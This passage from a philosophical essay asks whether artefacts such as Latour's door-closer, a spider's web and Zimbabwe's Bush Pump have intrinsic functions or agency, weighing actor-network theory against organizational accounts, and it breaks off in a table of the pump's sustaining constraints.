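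### The work that a door-closer saves

Latour begins with the hinge. People need an opening to get in and out of a building, but an opening also lets in cold air, rats and the noise of the Paris ring road. Hinges let visitors give a door a gentle push instead of knocking a hole in the wall and bricking it up behind them. He advises readers to list in two columns the work people would have to do without the door and the little they do with it. The difference is the work that the carpenter has *delegated* to the hinge. More generally, he works out what a nonhuman does by imagining what other people or things would have to do if it were absent. This substitution, he writes, "exactly sizes up the role, or function" of the thing.

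Even with a hinge, people forget to shut the door. The historians could train every visitor to shut it, or hire a porter and have only one person to discipline. But a porter's wages would use up the money for books and coffee, and even a porter who has been reliable for two months may fall asleep tomorrow. Most of the work on a hinge is in installing it, and after that it needs only occasional oil, whereas an employer has to keep a porter at the job every day. A spring that pulls the door shut seems to do the porter's task as reliably as a hinge.

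A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to go through quickly and not too close behind one another, or they get a bloody nose. Latour calls behaviour that a device imposes on its users *prescription*, a word he takes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich. A weak spring is easier on visitors but leaves the door half open. A hydraulic piston solves both problems by storing the energy of each visitor's push and releasing it slowly. But visitors need enough strength to load the piston, and Latour reports that neither his small nephews nor his grandmother could get through such a door unaided. People carrying furniture or parcels also have trouble, because the door won't stay open.

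Some prescriptions are much stricter. In Berlin, Latour examined a lock that traps the key after a tenant has opened the door. The tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through to the other side and turning it again, which relocks the door. The locksmiths thus made relocking mechanically necessary instead of appealing to the tenants' conscience. A determined tenant can still defeat the lock by turning the key while the door is open, so that the bolt sticks out and the door cannot close.

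Measuring a device by the labour it saves is an old idea. Esposito (2025), in *Homo ex Machina*, finds it in a Greek treatise once attributed to Aristotle and in Marx, who described a machine as performing the operations a worker once performed with similar tools. Esposito contrasts this with a view that became common after Descartes, in which a machine is an arrangement of moving parts that one can study without asking what anyone wants from it. Latour's test is close to Marx's description, although Latour lets the imagined substitutes be other devices as well as people. A function identified this way depends on somebody wanting the job done even if the device were absent.

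Latour explains in a note that the door-closer's hydraulic piston at La Villette worked but its spring did not. He still defends the wording of the notice against sociologists who would object to describing a machine in human terms. He argues that the closer already has a human shape in three senses, because people made it, it stands in for a person, and it shapes the conduct of the people who pass through. Calling it a mere mechanism would also be a choice of description. He concludes that the notice is accurate and that the closer really is on strike.

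### The citizen and the gun

Latour argued in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) that delegating a task can change what the person delegating it is trying to do. He made the argument again in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), a book chapter that incorporates the paper's material. His main example is a citizen holding a gun.

Supporters of gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. Taken to the extreme, the first slogan implies that a gun turns a good citizen into a killer, and the second that a gun is a neutral tool that only speeds up what its owner would have done anyway. Latour describes a meeting of two agents, in which an angry person who wants revenge but lacks the strength for it picks up a gun. The person may carry out the original plan, with the gun as only a tool, or may end up doing what the gun is built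 for, in which case the gun has determined the goal. Latour thinks a new goal that matches neither is more common, as when someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill.

He concludes that the actor is a "citizen-gun", rather than the citizen or the gun alone, and that the new goal belongs to the two together. He generalizes this to "Action is a property of associated entities". For example, a chimpanzee with a sharpened stick reaches the banana, and it is the US Air Force that flies, not the B-52. He also writes that nonhuman agents can have goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say", which treats a goal and a function as the same thing. In a milder case, the people who installed a speed bump on a campus wanted drivers to slow down for the students' safety, but drivers slow down to protect their suspension.

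These examples make it plausible that people's aims depend partly on the equipment around them, but it is less clear that the equipment shares those aims. In the story of the gun, only the citizen wants anything. The gun is an actant because it made a difference to which goal the citizen formed, but that doesn't show that the gun has a goal. Latour insists that the gun changes too, since a sporting gun becomes a weapon when somebody points it at a person. But the gun is physically the same. It has a new function only because its owner has a new purpose, which looks like a clear case of ascribed function.

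Mossio and colleagues define goals much more narrowly. For them, the goal states of a self-maintaining system are the stable states through which it can continue to exist. The citizen's body has such goals with or without a gun, but the citizen and the gun have none as a pair, because the pair does not keep itself in existence by shooting. This definition can't replace Latour's description, because his story is about revenge, which would not count as a goal under it. But it does separate what somebody is trying to achieve from what a system has to do to last, two questions that Latour conflates in his aside about engineers.

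### The organizational conditions applied to a door

An organizational theorist can accept everything Latour says about delegation and still ask whether the door-closer has a function of its own. The closer is a constraint, because the door would stay open without it and the closer's spring and piston are in the same state after the door has closed as before. The energy comes from the visitor's push. For the closer to have an intrinsic function, some system it belongs to must meet the three conditions that Mossio and colleagues set out. The nearest candidate is the door, with its frame, hinges and closer.

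1. *The part contributes to maintaining the system's organization.* The closer keeps heat in the building, and a gentle one spares the hinges some wear. But closing the door does not renew any part of the door, and each swing wears the spring a little. A heartbeat also wears the heart, but it delivers the oxygen and nutrients that the body uses to repair it.
2. *The system produces and maintains the part under constraints of its own.* A factory made the closer, a fitter installed it, and a caretaker oils it. The hinges and frame play no part in making a spring.
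3. *The system is organizationally differentiated.* The door does have distinct parts with distinct jobs, which can look like differentiation. However, the condition requires the system to have produced those parts itself, and the door has produced none of them.

The door fails all three conditions, so the closer's function is ascribed. The closer is for closing the door because its manufacturer, the building's owner and the people inside want the door closed.

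Choosing a different system changes the result somewhat. If the system is the living body of a historian working in the building, the closer helps to keep it warm, but the body does not produce door-closers. The closer is therefore useful to the historian, as oxygen is, but not functional. The whole research centre, including its staff, rooms and budget, is a harder case. The closer helps to keep the staff at work, and the staff get the closer repaired. Under the 2009 definition, the closer might therefore count as functional. The later requirement that constraints depend *directly* on one another would probably exclude it, because a shut door leads to a repaired spring only by way of warm offices, finished papers and next year's funding.

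Supporters of the organizational account leave some room for this possibility. Mossio and colleagues allow that a nose can have the secondary function of holding up glasses, in a way of living that includes "socio-technical interactions". Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, draws a firm contrast between organisms and artefacts, but adds in a footnote that artefacts might have intrinsic functions within a wider "socio-technical form of life". The door-closer would then have its function as part of a community, much as a heart has one as part of a body, but would still have none on its own. A village pump is an easier case than an office door for judging whether a community that repairs its equipment can give that equipment such a function.

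### An argument for dissolving the question

A defender of actor-network theory could object that the test rests on a false contrast between things that depend on others and things that do not. Latour never sets out this objection step by step, but his writings contain most of the material for it.

1. Every actant gets its capacities from other actants.
2. Organisms are actants, so they get their capacities from others too.
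3. A part has a function purely of its own only if the system it belongs to does not get its capacities from others.
4. Therefore, nothing has a function purely of its own.
5. Machines and organisms differ only in how much they depend on others, so the contrast between them is one of degree.

If this argument succeeds, nothing has a function of its own, so there is no point in asking whether a machine could have one.

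The door-closer illustrates the opening premise. It can close the door only if visitors push it open, and Latour points out that visitors arrive only if there are maps, roads under the ring road and a research group worth visiting. The premise also holds for organisms, since a heart is useless without oxygen and a scallop cannot live without the sea. Latour is mostly interested in people, and holds that tools have made them what they are. Latour (2002) refers to palaeontologists and historians of antiquity who hold that the emergence of technology and that of humanity have been intertwined for about two and a half million years.

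In the 1999 chapter, he also imagines somebody objecting to his symmetry between people and things on the grounds that "women make computer chips, but no computer has ever made women". He replies that common sense is not the safest guide, and that the prime mover of any action is a nested series of practices, which an observer can add up only by including every actant. This addresses who acts, but the objection was about who produces whom. Computers now control much of the machinery that makes chips, so the contrast is less neat than the objection suggests. Still, a human body grows and repairs itself in a way that no computer does, however the credit for an action is distributed.

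### Causal and organizational dependence

Organizational theorists accept that organisms get their capacities from others. According to Mossio and colleagues, living systems constantly exchange energy and matter with their surroundings and need this exchange to keep their organization, so a system's own activity is necessary but not sufficient for its existence. Barandiaran likewise grants that the functions of both organisms and artefacts are relational, in that understanding them requires looking at how each organism or artefact is coupled to its environment.

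The disagreement comes from two meanings of dependence. One thing depends *causally* on another if it would not exist, or would not act as it does, without the other. Everything depends causally on many things. Montévil and Mossio defined a narrower relation, *organizational* dependence, in which one constraint depends on another that channels a process producing or renewing it. Organizational closure requires a set of constraints to depend on one another in this narrower way, but they can also depend on things outside the set.

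A heart depends causally on the sun, through plants and food, but no organ helps maintain the sun, so the sun is not part of the loop. The heart and the lungs are both part of the loop because each channels processes that help renew the other. The door-closer depends causally on the visitor's arm, the factory and the caretaker. But nothing in the door channels a process that makes or renews another part of the door, so there is no loop for the closer to belong to.

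The premise about organisms is therefore true, but it would count against intrinsic functions only if having one required a system that did not depend on its surroundings at all. The organizational account does not require this. The word "purely" obscures the point because it can be read in two ways. If a function purely of its own is one that a part would have without any outside help, nothing has such a function, and no organizational theorist has said otherwise. But if a part has the function because of its place among mutually dependent constraints, the organism's dependence on food and air does not remove it.

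The claim that the contrast is one of degree is more plausible. Montévil and Mossio accept that the tendency toward organizational closure comes in degrees. A person with a pacemaker, for example, depends on a constraint that no human body makes. But these degrees concern how densely a system's constraints renew one another. There can be many intermediate cases between a door and a bacterium, but the door is not one of them, because its constraints do not renew one another at all.

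The argument would be better aimed at the requirement that dependence be direct, which is the weak point in the definition. Without that requirement, the research centre and its door-closer might form a loop after all, and intrinsic functions would be hard to distinguish from ascribed ones. This difficulty would not depend on whether organisms need food.

### Whose standard a strike assumes

If what makes something a malfunction is a real question, critics can accuse actor-network theorists of avoiding it while using words that already assume an answer. A strike is a refusal to do work that somebody expects, and a breakdown is a failure at a task. A snapped spring obeys the same physical laws as an intact one, so calling the door-closer broken, like calling a program's output an error, brings in a norm.

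Barandiaran argues that nothing has a function unless it could malfunction, because otherwise talk of functions would add nothing to a description of what happens. In his example, a planet whose orbit becomes unstable has done nothing wrong. The European Space Agency might be using the orbit to direct a spacecraft toward a comet, and the orbit would then serve the agency's project better or worse, but that standard comes from outside the planet. The charge against Latour is that he describes the door-closer as malfunctioning without saying whose standard it fails to meet. In his explanation of the strike, he writes that neither people nor things always do "the job expected of them", but he does not say who expects it.

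This matters because people at La Villette could want different things from the door. The staff wanted it shut, but somebody carrying a wardrobe through it would have preferred the closer broken. A closer strong enough to push aside a wedge would suit the staff but hinder the person with the wardrobe. Latour describes such conflicts by calling what a set-up is supposed to get people and things to do its *programme of action*, and whatever works against this an *antiprogramme*. However, he describes the programmes as "chosen for the analysis", so an analyst who sided with the person carrying the wardrobe could presumably swap the labels.

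Imagining a substitute does not supply the missing standard either, because this test measures what a thing actually does. A broken closer does nothing, so nobody would have to do anything in its place, and by this test it has no function. Calling it broken requires comparing it with what it did before or with what somebody wants from it. The test also counts effects that are not functions. If hearts were silent, doctors would need another way to get the information they now get by listening, so by this test making a noise would be part of a heart's role, along with pumping blood. Systemic theories of function have the same difficulty.

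Latour accepts that people can be wrong about who or what performs an action. The old hospital at Beaune has a mechanical meat roaster with a small smiling figure, *le Petit Bertrand*, who seems to turn the spit. As children, Latour and others liked to believe that the figure did the work, but a heavy hidden stone drives the mechanism. Latour has no comparable way to say that people are wrong about a failure. When an overhead projector breaks down during a lecture, he shows well how repairers gather around it and how one silent object turns into many parts, each with "its role and function". But he takes the breakdown as his starting point and does not ask what makes it true that the projector has broken down.

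This omission does little harm for machines. An observer can report the staff's complaint, the removal man's relief and the manufacturer's specification, and if the door-closer's function is ascribed, there is no further standard to find. The charge that the theory is evasive is more serious for organisms, because a heart can be failing when nobody has complained of it.

### Artefacts defined by their effects

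One way to avoid assuming a norm is to describe machines without mentioning functions. Vaccari and Parente (2025), in *Artefacts as Realizers*, try this for artefacts in general. They reject the views that artefacts are essentially functional objects and that a shared function makes two artefacts the same kind of thing. Suppose John opens an expensive bottle of wine to impress his father-in-law, whose money John's wife stands to inherit. One could say that the corkscrew is for opening the bottle, for impressing the guest or for improving John's finances, and they see no principled way to choose the right level of detail.

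They propose to treat an artefact as a *realizer*, a physical structure that brings about effects, called *realizations*, whether or not anybody intended them. The central question is then what the artefact causally contributes to a particular outcome in a particular context. The door-closer's realizations include intended effects, such as shut doors and warm offices, and unintended ones, such as bruised noses and a well-known sociology paper. On this account, a function is an effect that repeated practice has made stable and recognizable.

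Vaccari and Parente acknowledge that this leaves them with the problem of norms, since a function concerns what an artefact *should* do as well as what it does. They answer that norms come from the practices in which people make and use things. A hammer abandoned in a forest still has effects, such as sheltering insects and fungi. But if they are right about norms, the hammer can no longer fail at anything once no practice involves it, whereas a scallop's threads can fail to hold the animal in place even if nobody has ever seen it.

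They also admit a risk of triviality, since everything from subatomic particles to galaxies has effects and so could count as a realizer. They restrict the theory to artefacts, which they distinguish by material permanence, unity as a system and the capacity to produce similar effects repeatedly. But a heart is also durable and unified, and it produces a similar effect with every beat. Their account separates artefacts from organs by the further claim that artefacts are essential to human practices.

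This proposal is useful because it identifies the source of the norm that Latour left unstated. A broken closer is as much a realizer as a working one, since it brings about a draught instead of warmth, and only people's practices make the draught a failure. An organizational theorist would say much the same by calling the closer's function ascribed. The proposal offers little about organisms. In an aside on peacocks, Vaccari and Parente write that the organism "simply functions" within its environment, which does not develop the idea of biological function.

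### What a method of description owes

A defender of actor-network theory can also answer the charge of evasion more simply, by saying that a method of description does not need to provide a theory of norms. An anthropologist can record what villagers believe about the causes of an illness without providing a theory of medicine. Latour (1999), who objects to the word "theory" in the approach's name, calls it "more a method" for following how actors build their own worlds than an alternative social theory. An observer using this method would record who put up the notice about the strike and what happened next, and would not have to decide whether the closer had any obligation to work.

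Even the chapter about the gun offers support for this reading. Latour denies there that he wants to "throw everything into the same pot". He writes that he cannot start from fully formed subjects and objects, but that he may arrive at them. He could also arrive at a distinction between bodies that renew their own parts and doors that do not.

This answer is sound, but an observer who has no theory of norms has no basis for claiming that nothing has a norm of its own. A defender can therefore answer the charge of evasion by treating the theory as a method, or argue that the theory dissolves the question about machines, but can't do both.

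Latour does not always accept that limit. He recorded the notice on the door, but he also judged it accurate. In the abstract of a companion to the 1994 paper, he writes that humans and nonhumans as two extremes are "devoid of meaning", and that one can in no sense say that a human or a technique exists. In the 1999 chapter, he similarly claims that people and things in modern collectives are so closely involved that there is "no plausible sense" in which one can distinguish artefact, corporate body and subject. His evidence is that people and things act together and change one another in the process. That is often true, but things that act together can still differ, including in whether they produce and repair their own parts.

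The rule of method can therefore be kept, since an observer who follows it can still discover that the historian's body maintains itself and the spring does not. But the claim that no such difference exists must be rejected. If everyone left La Halle aux Cuirs for good, the spring would stay broken, while the rats that the door was meant to keep out would go on maintaining their own hearts.

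## A spider and its web

A spider's web wears out much faster than a door-closer, but the spider that uses the web also spins and mends it, with silk from its own body. The anthropologist Tim Ingold based a fable criticizing actor-network theory on this fact. *When ANT Meets SPIDER* (2008) is a conversation between two arthropods on a forest floor. ANT, named after the theory's initials, defends distributed agency, and SPIDER argues for Ingold's own view.

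ANT describes his colony as a network in which each ant is only one node. The power to make things happen belongs to the whole network, which also includes pine needles, aphids and larvae. On his mating flight, ANT flew into a web and barely got free. He wonders whether the spider or the web trapped him, and decides it was a hybrid of both, helped by the twigs and grass stems that held the web up.

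SPIDER replies that her web is a condition of her acting, not an agent or a partner in catching anything. She lays the threads before any fly arrives, feels the fly's movements through them, and runs along them to reach it. The web is to her what air is to a butterfly. A butterfly flies partly on currents that its own wings stir up, so it cannot fly without air, but it does not dance with the air as it dances with another butterfly. *Tim Ingold & the liveliness of the living* (Ivakhiv, 2011) quotes the original wording, which says that air and water "are not objects that act" but media around living things.

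### Skill and development

SPIDER objects mainly to symmetry, because ANT puts everything that is not an ant, from grains of sand to aphids, into one category. SPIDER and a leaf both quiver in the breeze, but each of her movements is also a movement of attention, because she is feeling for vibrations and adjusting to them. In her view, action is this close coupling of movement and perception. Maintaining the coupling as conditions change takes skill, which a creature acquires only as its body grows and develops in an environment. Sand and silk do not develop in this way, so they have no skill and do not act.

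None of this requires planning. SPIDER makes fun of a human philosopher who thinks only creatures with minds can act. She recalls the centipede that stopped to think about how it moved its legs and could no longer walk. She therefore draws the line much lower than Pickering, who reserved intentions for humans.

The step about development is the weakest. A machine that steers by its own sensors also couples movement with sensing, so only the requirement of development excludes it. SPIDER supports that requirement by saying that skill does not come ready-made, which may be true of animals but doesn't show that nothing could have skill without developing it. SPIDER also names the nervous system as the key difference between an aphid and a grain of sand. By that standard bacteria would not act, although they too adjust their movements to what they sense. Bråten, in *Ant, spider and DNA*, continues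 the fable with a third character, DNA, who complains that ANT and SPIDER are both blind to invisible beings like itself. A spider's ability to spin presumably does depend a good deal on its genes.

### Points and lines

Ingold also objects to the picture of a network. In ANT's world, things such as a spider, a web and a twig come first, and a relation links two of them. SPIDER sees lines of growth and movement, and for her a thing is a place where many lines are knotted together. Her threads trail off to twigs, the twigs are the visible tips of root systems, and her body is also a tissue of strands. She calls this tangle a *meshwork*.

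A river illustrates the difference. A line drawn from bank to bank represents the relation between the banks, but the river runs at right angles to that line. Ingold takes this idea from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and applies it to the web. A thread is a path along which the spider lives, and meeting a fly is one of the things that can happen on it. The thread does not join the spider to the fly, since it was there before the fly.

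This criticism only partly applies to Latour. In *Reassembling the Social*, he denies that his networks have the shape of connected points. He uses "network" as a measure of how good a description is, and in a good one every participant does something. Ingold concedes in *Being Alive* (2011), where he reprinted the fable, that the French word *réseau* can also mean netting or a spider's web, and that the English translation misled people. A reader of Ivakhiv's post complained that the theory is about precisely the relation between butterfly and air. Ivakhiv called this a fair point, but thought that Ingold wanted to distinguish more kinds of agency than actor-network theory usually does. That objection still holds if networks are understood as Latour intends, because a description can show every participant doing something and still leave out how a spider's part differs from a thread's.

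### Three conditions for an agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a more exact account of the difference. The paper, written for researchers who study robots and simple organisms, sets three conditions for being an agent, each necessary and together sufficient.

The first requirement is *individuality*, which means that an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings. When an observer calls a desk, a lamp and a pen a "workplace", the observer draws the boundary. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer, itself an agent, would need another, and so on without end.

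*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is the active source of its exchanges with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two obvious ways to define this. An agent need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. Nor is it enough to measure which side statistically influences the other, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in nearly the same way after the first instant. They settle on a weaker idea, that the agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other:

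- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the changes in the agent and in the environment each depend on both states. Q stands for all the conditions on this exchange, and p for those that the agent can alter. The third equation holds only during some interval T, when the agent's own state produces a change in p. The diver's leg muscles produce such a change at the moment of the jump, by taking the diver from solid ground into free fall. After that, gravity causes most of the movement, but the dive is still the diver's action.

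The third condition, *normativity*, requires the agent to regulate the exchange by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) describes agents as systems in which actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria.

The 2009 paper applies the conditions to five cases, and only one meets all three.

| Case | Marks itself off | Active source | Own norm |
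|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A bacterium and an empty web

The philosopher Evan Thompson, quoted by Villalobos and Ward (2015) in *Living Systems*, describes how the bacterium behaves in water where sugar is more concentrated on one side. It tumbles about until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sugar rises, and then swims forward. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that an *E. coli* bacterium registers only whether an intensity is rising or falling, and that its position in space makes no difference from its own point of view.

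The bacterium separates itself from its surroundings by making its own parts, including the membrane around them. It is the active source of the exchange because it changes the rotation of its flagella, the whip-like threads that drive it. In the equations, p could be how often the flagella switch direction. The sugar affects the cell and the cell uses up sugar, but only the cell resets p. Finally, the bacterium swims by a norm of its own, because it needs food to go on rebuilding itself, and sugar is food only for a metabolism that can use it. It would be failing if it swam steadily away from sugar it needed. A speck of dust has no such need, so it can't fail by drifting the same way.

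Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. This matters because they think the whole system has to be involved in the regulation, and they leave open how to classify a reflex that helps the body but works independently of the rest of it. A bacterium whose sensors steered it toward a chemical regardless of the state of the cell would be a less certain example.

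Suppose now that the spider has died and its web is still hanging between two stems. The web fails all three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The threads hold one another taut, so there is a kind of mutual dependence among them. But tension makes no silk, and no thread channels a process that renews another. The web had its shape from the spider, and it will decay.
- *Asymmetry.* A fly that blunders into the web sticks to it and shakes it. The web makes a large difference to the fly, so it is an actant. It does not alter the conditions of the exchange, for instance by tightening a thread or moving to a better place.
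- *Normativity.* A torn web catches fewer flies, which was bad for the spider while it lived. Nothing is now at stake for the web.

SPIDER's claim that the web does not act is compatible with the web having an intrinsic function, since a heart has one and is not an agent either. While the spider was alive, its body produced the web and the web helped to feed that body, so catching flies was an intrinsic function of the web by Mossio and colleagues' definition. The later requirement of direct dependence makes this less certain, because digestion comes between a caught fly and new silk. Barandiaran and colleagues also leave it open whether things outside the body that constantly depend on an agent are parts of it. Whether or not the web has an intrinsic function, a machine would not have one just because it acted in some sense.

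### Whether an agent needs a boundary

Ingold agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues that the web is not an agent, but their reasons conflict. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency starts from an individual that separates itself from its surroundings. Ingold denies that organisms are such individuals. In *Being Alive* he writes that "the organism is not limited by the skin. It, too, leaks", and he wants biologists to take the spreading threads of a fungus as their model of a living thing. One can therefore deny that things act, as Ingold does, without accepting that organisms have organizational closure or any other boundary of their own.

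The gap is narrower than this suggests. Meincke (2018) argues in *Autopoiesis, Biological Autonomy and the Process View of Life* that an organism with organizational closure is a process and not a self-contained thing. Even its constraints are processes, just slower than the ones they channel. Meincke's organisms fit well with the biology Ingold wants, in which boundaries persist only because materials keep flowing across them.

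They still differ over what counts as part of an agent. The detailed definition counts a process as part of an agent if it depends on at least one other process in a network, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. This resembles organizational closure but is looser, because it covers processes of any kind and includes indirect dependence. It also allows agents that are not alive, such as self-sustaining patterns of habit. Ingold has no equivalent test, so he can say that the strands are densely knotted in the spider and looser toward the grass, but not that the silk gland is part of the spider and the grass stem is not.

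This probably leaves him without an account of failure. According to SPIDER, skilled creatures attune their movements to what they perceive, and a spider that pounces on the wrong part of the web has done this badly. But if the spider is only part of a tangle of lines, it is hard to say for whom the pounce is bad. Under the definition, it is bad for the spider, because its network of processes will run down if it keeps missing flies.

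### Acting with air, thread and flies

An actor-network theorist can reply that the spider, too, acts only with air, thread and flies. Latour denies that outside contributions reduce what an actor does. A marionette with more strings can move in more ways, so the spider would be no less an actor if ANT counted the threads among the participants.

In *The Actor-Enacted*, published in the volume where Ingold's fable first appeared, Law and Mol (2008) make a similar case about sheep in Cumbria during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. Infected sheep often have mild symptoms that vets can miss, so virus, sheep, farmers and vets together make diagnosis difficult. One farmer estimated that a new hill flock needs three to five years to learn its boundaries and safe paths. In April 2001, the government exempted flocks with this knowledge from one of the culls, on condition of strict hygiene. The sheep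 had changed policy in London without any strategy, and Law and Mol conclude that acting is different from being in control.

SPIDER could accept nearly all of this, and the flock's slowly acquired knowledge is a good example of what she means by skill. But Law and Mol use much the same test for an actor as Latour, and the virus meets it as easily as the sheep do.

The condition of asymmetry doesn't require an agent to act alone, so the reply doesn't show that the spider fails it. The gliding bird needs wind and the diver needs gravity. The spider needs air, thread and flies, but it still changes how they affect it by choosing where to spin and by running to the part of the web that shakes. It need not be doing anything when a fly is caught, because spinning the web corresponds to the diver's jump and the fly's sticking to the web corresponds to the fall. Wind can also change how these things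 affect the spider, by tearing the web, but it does so by accident, whereas an agent makes such changes systematically and repeatedly.

ANT makes a better point when he tells SPIDER that a fly could claim to be an agent too. That claim would be correct under the definition, because a system is an agent with respect to a particular exchange, and a fly that struggles to get loose is regulating its own exchange with the web. The spider and the fly can both be agents in the same event, each as part of the other's environment, without the thread also being an agent.

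Villalobos and Ward raise the harder problem that the bacterium's sensing and movement each depend on the other. This loop has no starting point, so an observer who says that the bacterium begins the exchange, or directs itself at the sugar, has chosen one. They add that a candle flame also takes up oxygen and ignores nitrogen, yet nobody thinks it is looking for oxygen.

Their argument would work against a definition that required the agent to come first, but the 2009 definition requires only that one side reset the conditions of the exchange. Part of a circular process can do this even if the process has no beginning. The flame does not qualify, because it always draws in air by the same process and doesn't switch to another when oxygen runs short. But Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. If p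 is treated as a variable, the third equation merges into the first two, and the description no longer includes the asymmetry.

Asymmetry alone therefore cannot distinguish organisms from machines. A working door-closer systematically and repeatedly changes the conditions between a warm room and a cold street, every time somebody comes in. It is not an agent because its parts do not sustain one another, but Ingold rejects the requirement that an individual's parts do so.

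## A village water pump in Zimbabwe

Villagers in Zimbabwe mend their hand pumps but get them from a factory, whereas a spider makes and mends its own web. The pump therefore falls somewhere between the web and the door-closer at La Villette. It is a better candidate than the door-closer for having a function within a larger system, because the people who look after it also drink the water.

Marianne de Laet and Annemarie Mol made this pump a standard example in the sociology of technology. In *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, Mol and de Laet (2000) argued that the pump was an "appropriate technology" because it was *fluid*. The study was later published in Spanish as *La bomba Bush de Zimbabue* (de Laet and Mol, 2012). Spinuzzi (2005), in *Reading Roundup*, counts it as actor-network theory or one of its later variants, and de Laet and Mol treat the pump as an actor. They also say they love the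 pump, in a style that the anthropologist Peter Redfield (2015) calls tongue-in-cheek.

### Four places to draw the edge

Tommy Murgatroyd, a water-supply officer in Matabeleland, designed the first Bush Pump in 1933. According to the Zimbabwe Government's *Bush Pump Zimbabwe Standard Specification*, some of his early pumps survive. De Laet and Mol describe the later B type, which has been a national standard since 1989 and owes much to Peter Morgan, a government microbiologist. A steel base holds up the spout, and a handle pivots on a wooden block at the top. The handle moves steel rods inside a pipe that runs down the borehole, and the rods move a piston in a brass cylinder. Each upstroke lifts the water above the piston and draws more in through a one-way valve below. The pump can raise water from 100 metres down and serve up to 250 people.

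On the narrowest description, the pump consists of these parts, and it works if water comes out when somebody moves the handle. But de Laet and Mol point out that a newly delivered pump gives no water. It needs a borehole, a casing to stop the hole's walls from collapsing, and a concrete apron to keep spilled water from running back down.

If the borehole and apron count as part of the pump, it becomes a device for providing health, and how well it works depends on how clean its water is. This is usually measured by counting *E. coli*, a gut bacterium whose presence suggests that the water may also contain other germs from faeces. In the rainy season of 1988, a research institute in Harare found an average of about 6 per 100 millilitres in water from Bush Pumps, 34 in water from bucket pumps and 266 in poorly protected wells. An international reference centre in The Hague sets the limit at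 2.5. The average Bush Pump failed this standard, although it did far better than anything else available.

De Laet and Mol follow Morgan in thinking that the comparison with local alternatives matters more than the bacterial count alone. A bucket pump with a count of 25 may be worth keeping if the count at the nearest other well is ten times as high. The same count can also carry different risks in different places, because people tolerate familiar strains better than unfamiliar ones. A small, stable group of users may stay well on water that would make visitors ill.

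A third description includes the village. Villagers can sink the borehole themselves with a hand-operated drill. In the manufacturer's film, women push the crossbar round, men sit on it to add weight, and children dance. De Laet and Mol admit that they don't know what the women thought of this. The instructions tell installers to consult the local water diviner before choosing a site. UNICEF staff in Harare described wells with plenty of clean water that women avoided because nobody had consulted the *nganga*, who is in charge of sacred places and rituals. On this description, the pump works only if it brings together people who will take care of it. Some villages are too large for anyone to feel that the pump is theirs, and a group of about five related families may look after one better.

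The widest description of the pump includes the nation. Zimbabwean firms make the pump to Zimbabwean standards, and a subsidized pump gives a remote village a practical connection to the state. UNICEF, which usually brings its own model, bought ten B types for testing in 1987 and soon adopted the pump. By early 1998 there were about 32,000 Bush Pumps of all types in the country. At this scale the pump works if factories keep making it and its parts. For years that depended on one factory and the engineer who ran it. By 1998, according to Morgan, six companies made the pump well and another six moderately well.

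### Tyre rubber and steel bars

Much can go wrong with a Bush Pump before it stops giving water. When the leather seals on the piston wear out and no new ones are available, a piece cut from an old tyre will do for a while. According to the manual, caretakers should keep every bolt tight, but users did not bother and caretakers lost the spanners, so the makers redesigned some bolts to need less tightening. Morgan has seen pumps with none of the bolts that should join the body to the base. The body was heavy enough to stay in place without them. On a tour with a Swiss visitor, he found a pump with no bolts in its handle. The villagers had pushed steel bars through the holes instead, and the pump still worked.

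De Laet and Mol call the pump fluid because its parts, its boundaries and its success can all change by degrees without the whole pump failing. They contrast it with technologies that fail when a single element is missing, such as a French lighting kit that was useless in Africa without a non-standard plug. The pump's fluidity has limits, since a Bush Pump is never a bucket pump, and at some point everything fails. They also call its designer, Morgan, fluid because he refused to patent the pump, gave others the credit for it, and went to see what villagers had made of it instead of restoring it to its original condition.

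The word "fluid" covers two things that are better kept apart. First, the pump still lifts water with tyre rubber in place of leather because of how it is built, regardless of what anyone wants from it. Second, the pump's boundary moves because people have several purposes for it. Each of the four descriptions has a fairly definite boundary once somebody has said whether the pump is for water, health, community or nation-building. This is what one would expect if the pump's function is ascribed.

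De Laet and Mol might reply that organisms have fluid boundaries too. In a note, they ask whether it makes biological sense to treat people and their gut bacteria as separate beings. It may not, but that depends on how people and bacteria sustain each other, not on what a health ministry wants to measure.

### The village as a self-maintaining system

Organizational closure would give the pump and village a boundary that does not depend on anyone's purposes. Each constraint in a closed set must depend directly on another in the set and have another depend on it, and the set must not split into two sets that each meet this condition. The table below lists the main candidate constraints. The time scales are rough estimates, except for the life of the wooden block, which Morgan (1989), in *The Zimbabwe Bush Pump*, puts at at least one decade and usually two.

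| Constraint | Acts over | Lasts | What renews it | What it helps to renew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Seconds | A few years for a seal, 10–20 for the block | Repair skills, tools, factory | Villagers' health |
| Borehole and apron | Seconds to seasons | Decades | Repair skills, tools | Villagers' health |
| Repair skills | Hours | Years, with practice | Villagers' health, state programme | Pump, borehole |
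| Tools | Minutes | Years | Factory, state programme | Pump, borehole |
| Villagers' health | Hours to days | Days without water | Their own organs, using water and food | Repair skills |
| Factory | Days | Decades | Its workers, machinery and orders | Pump, tools |
| State programme | Months | Years | Officials, taxes, foreign aid | Repair skills, tools, factory |

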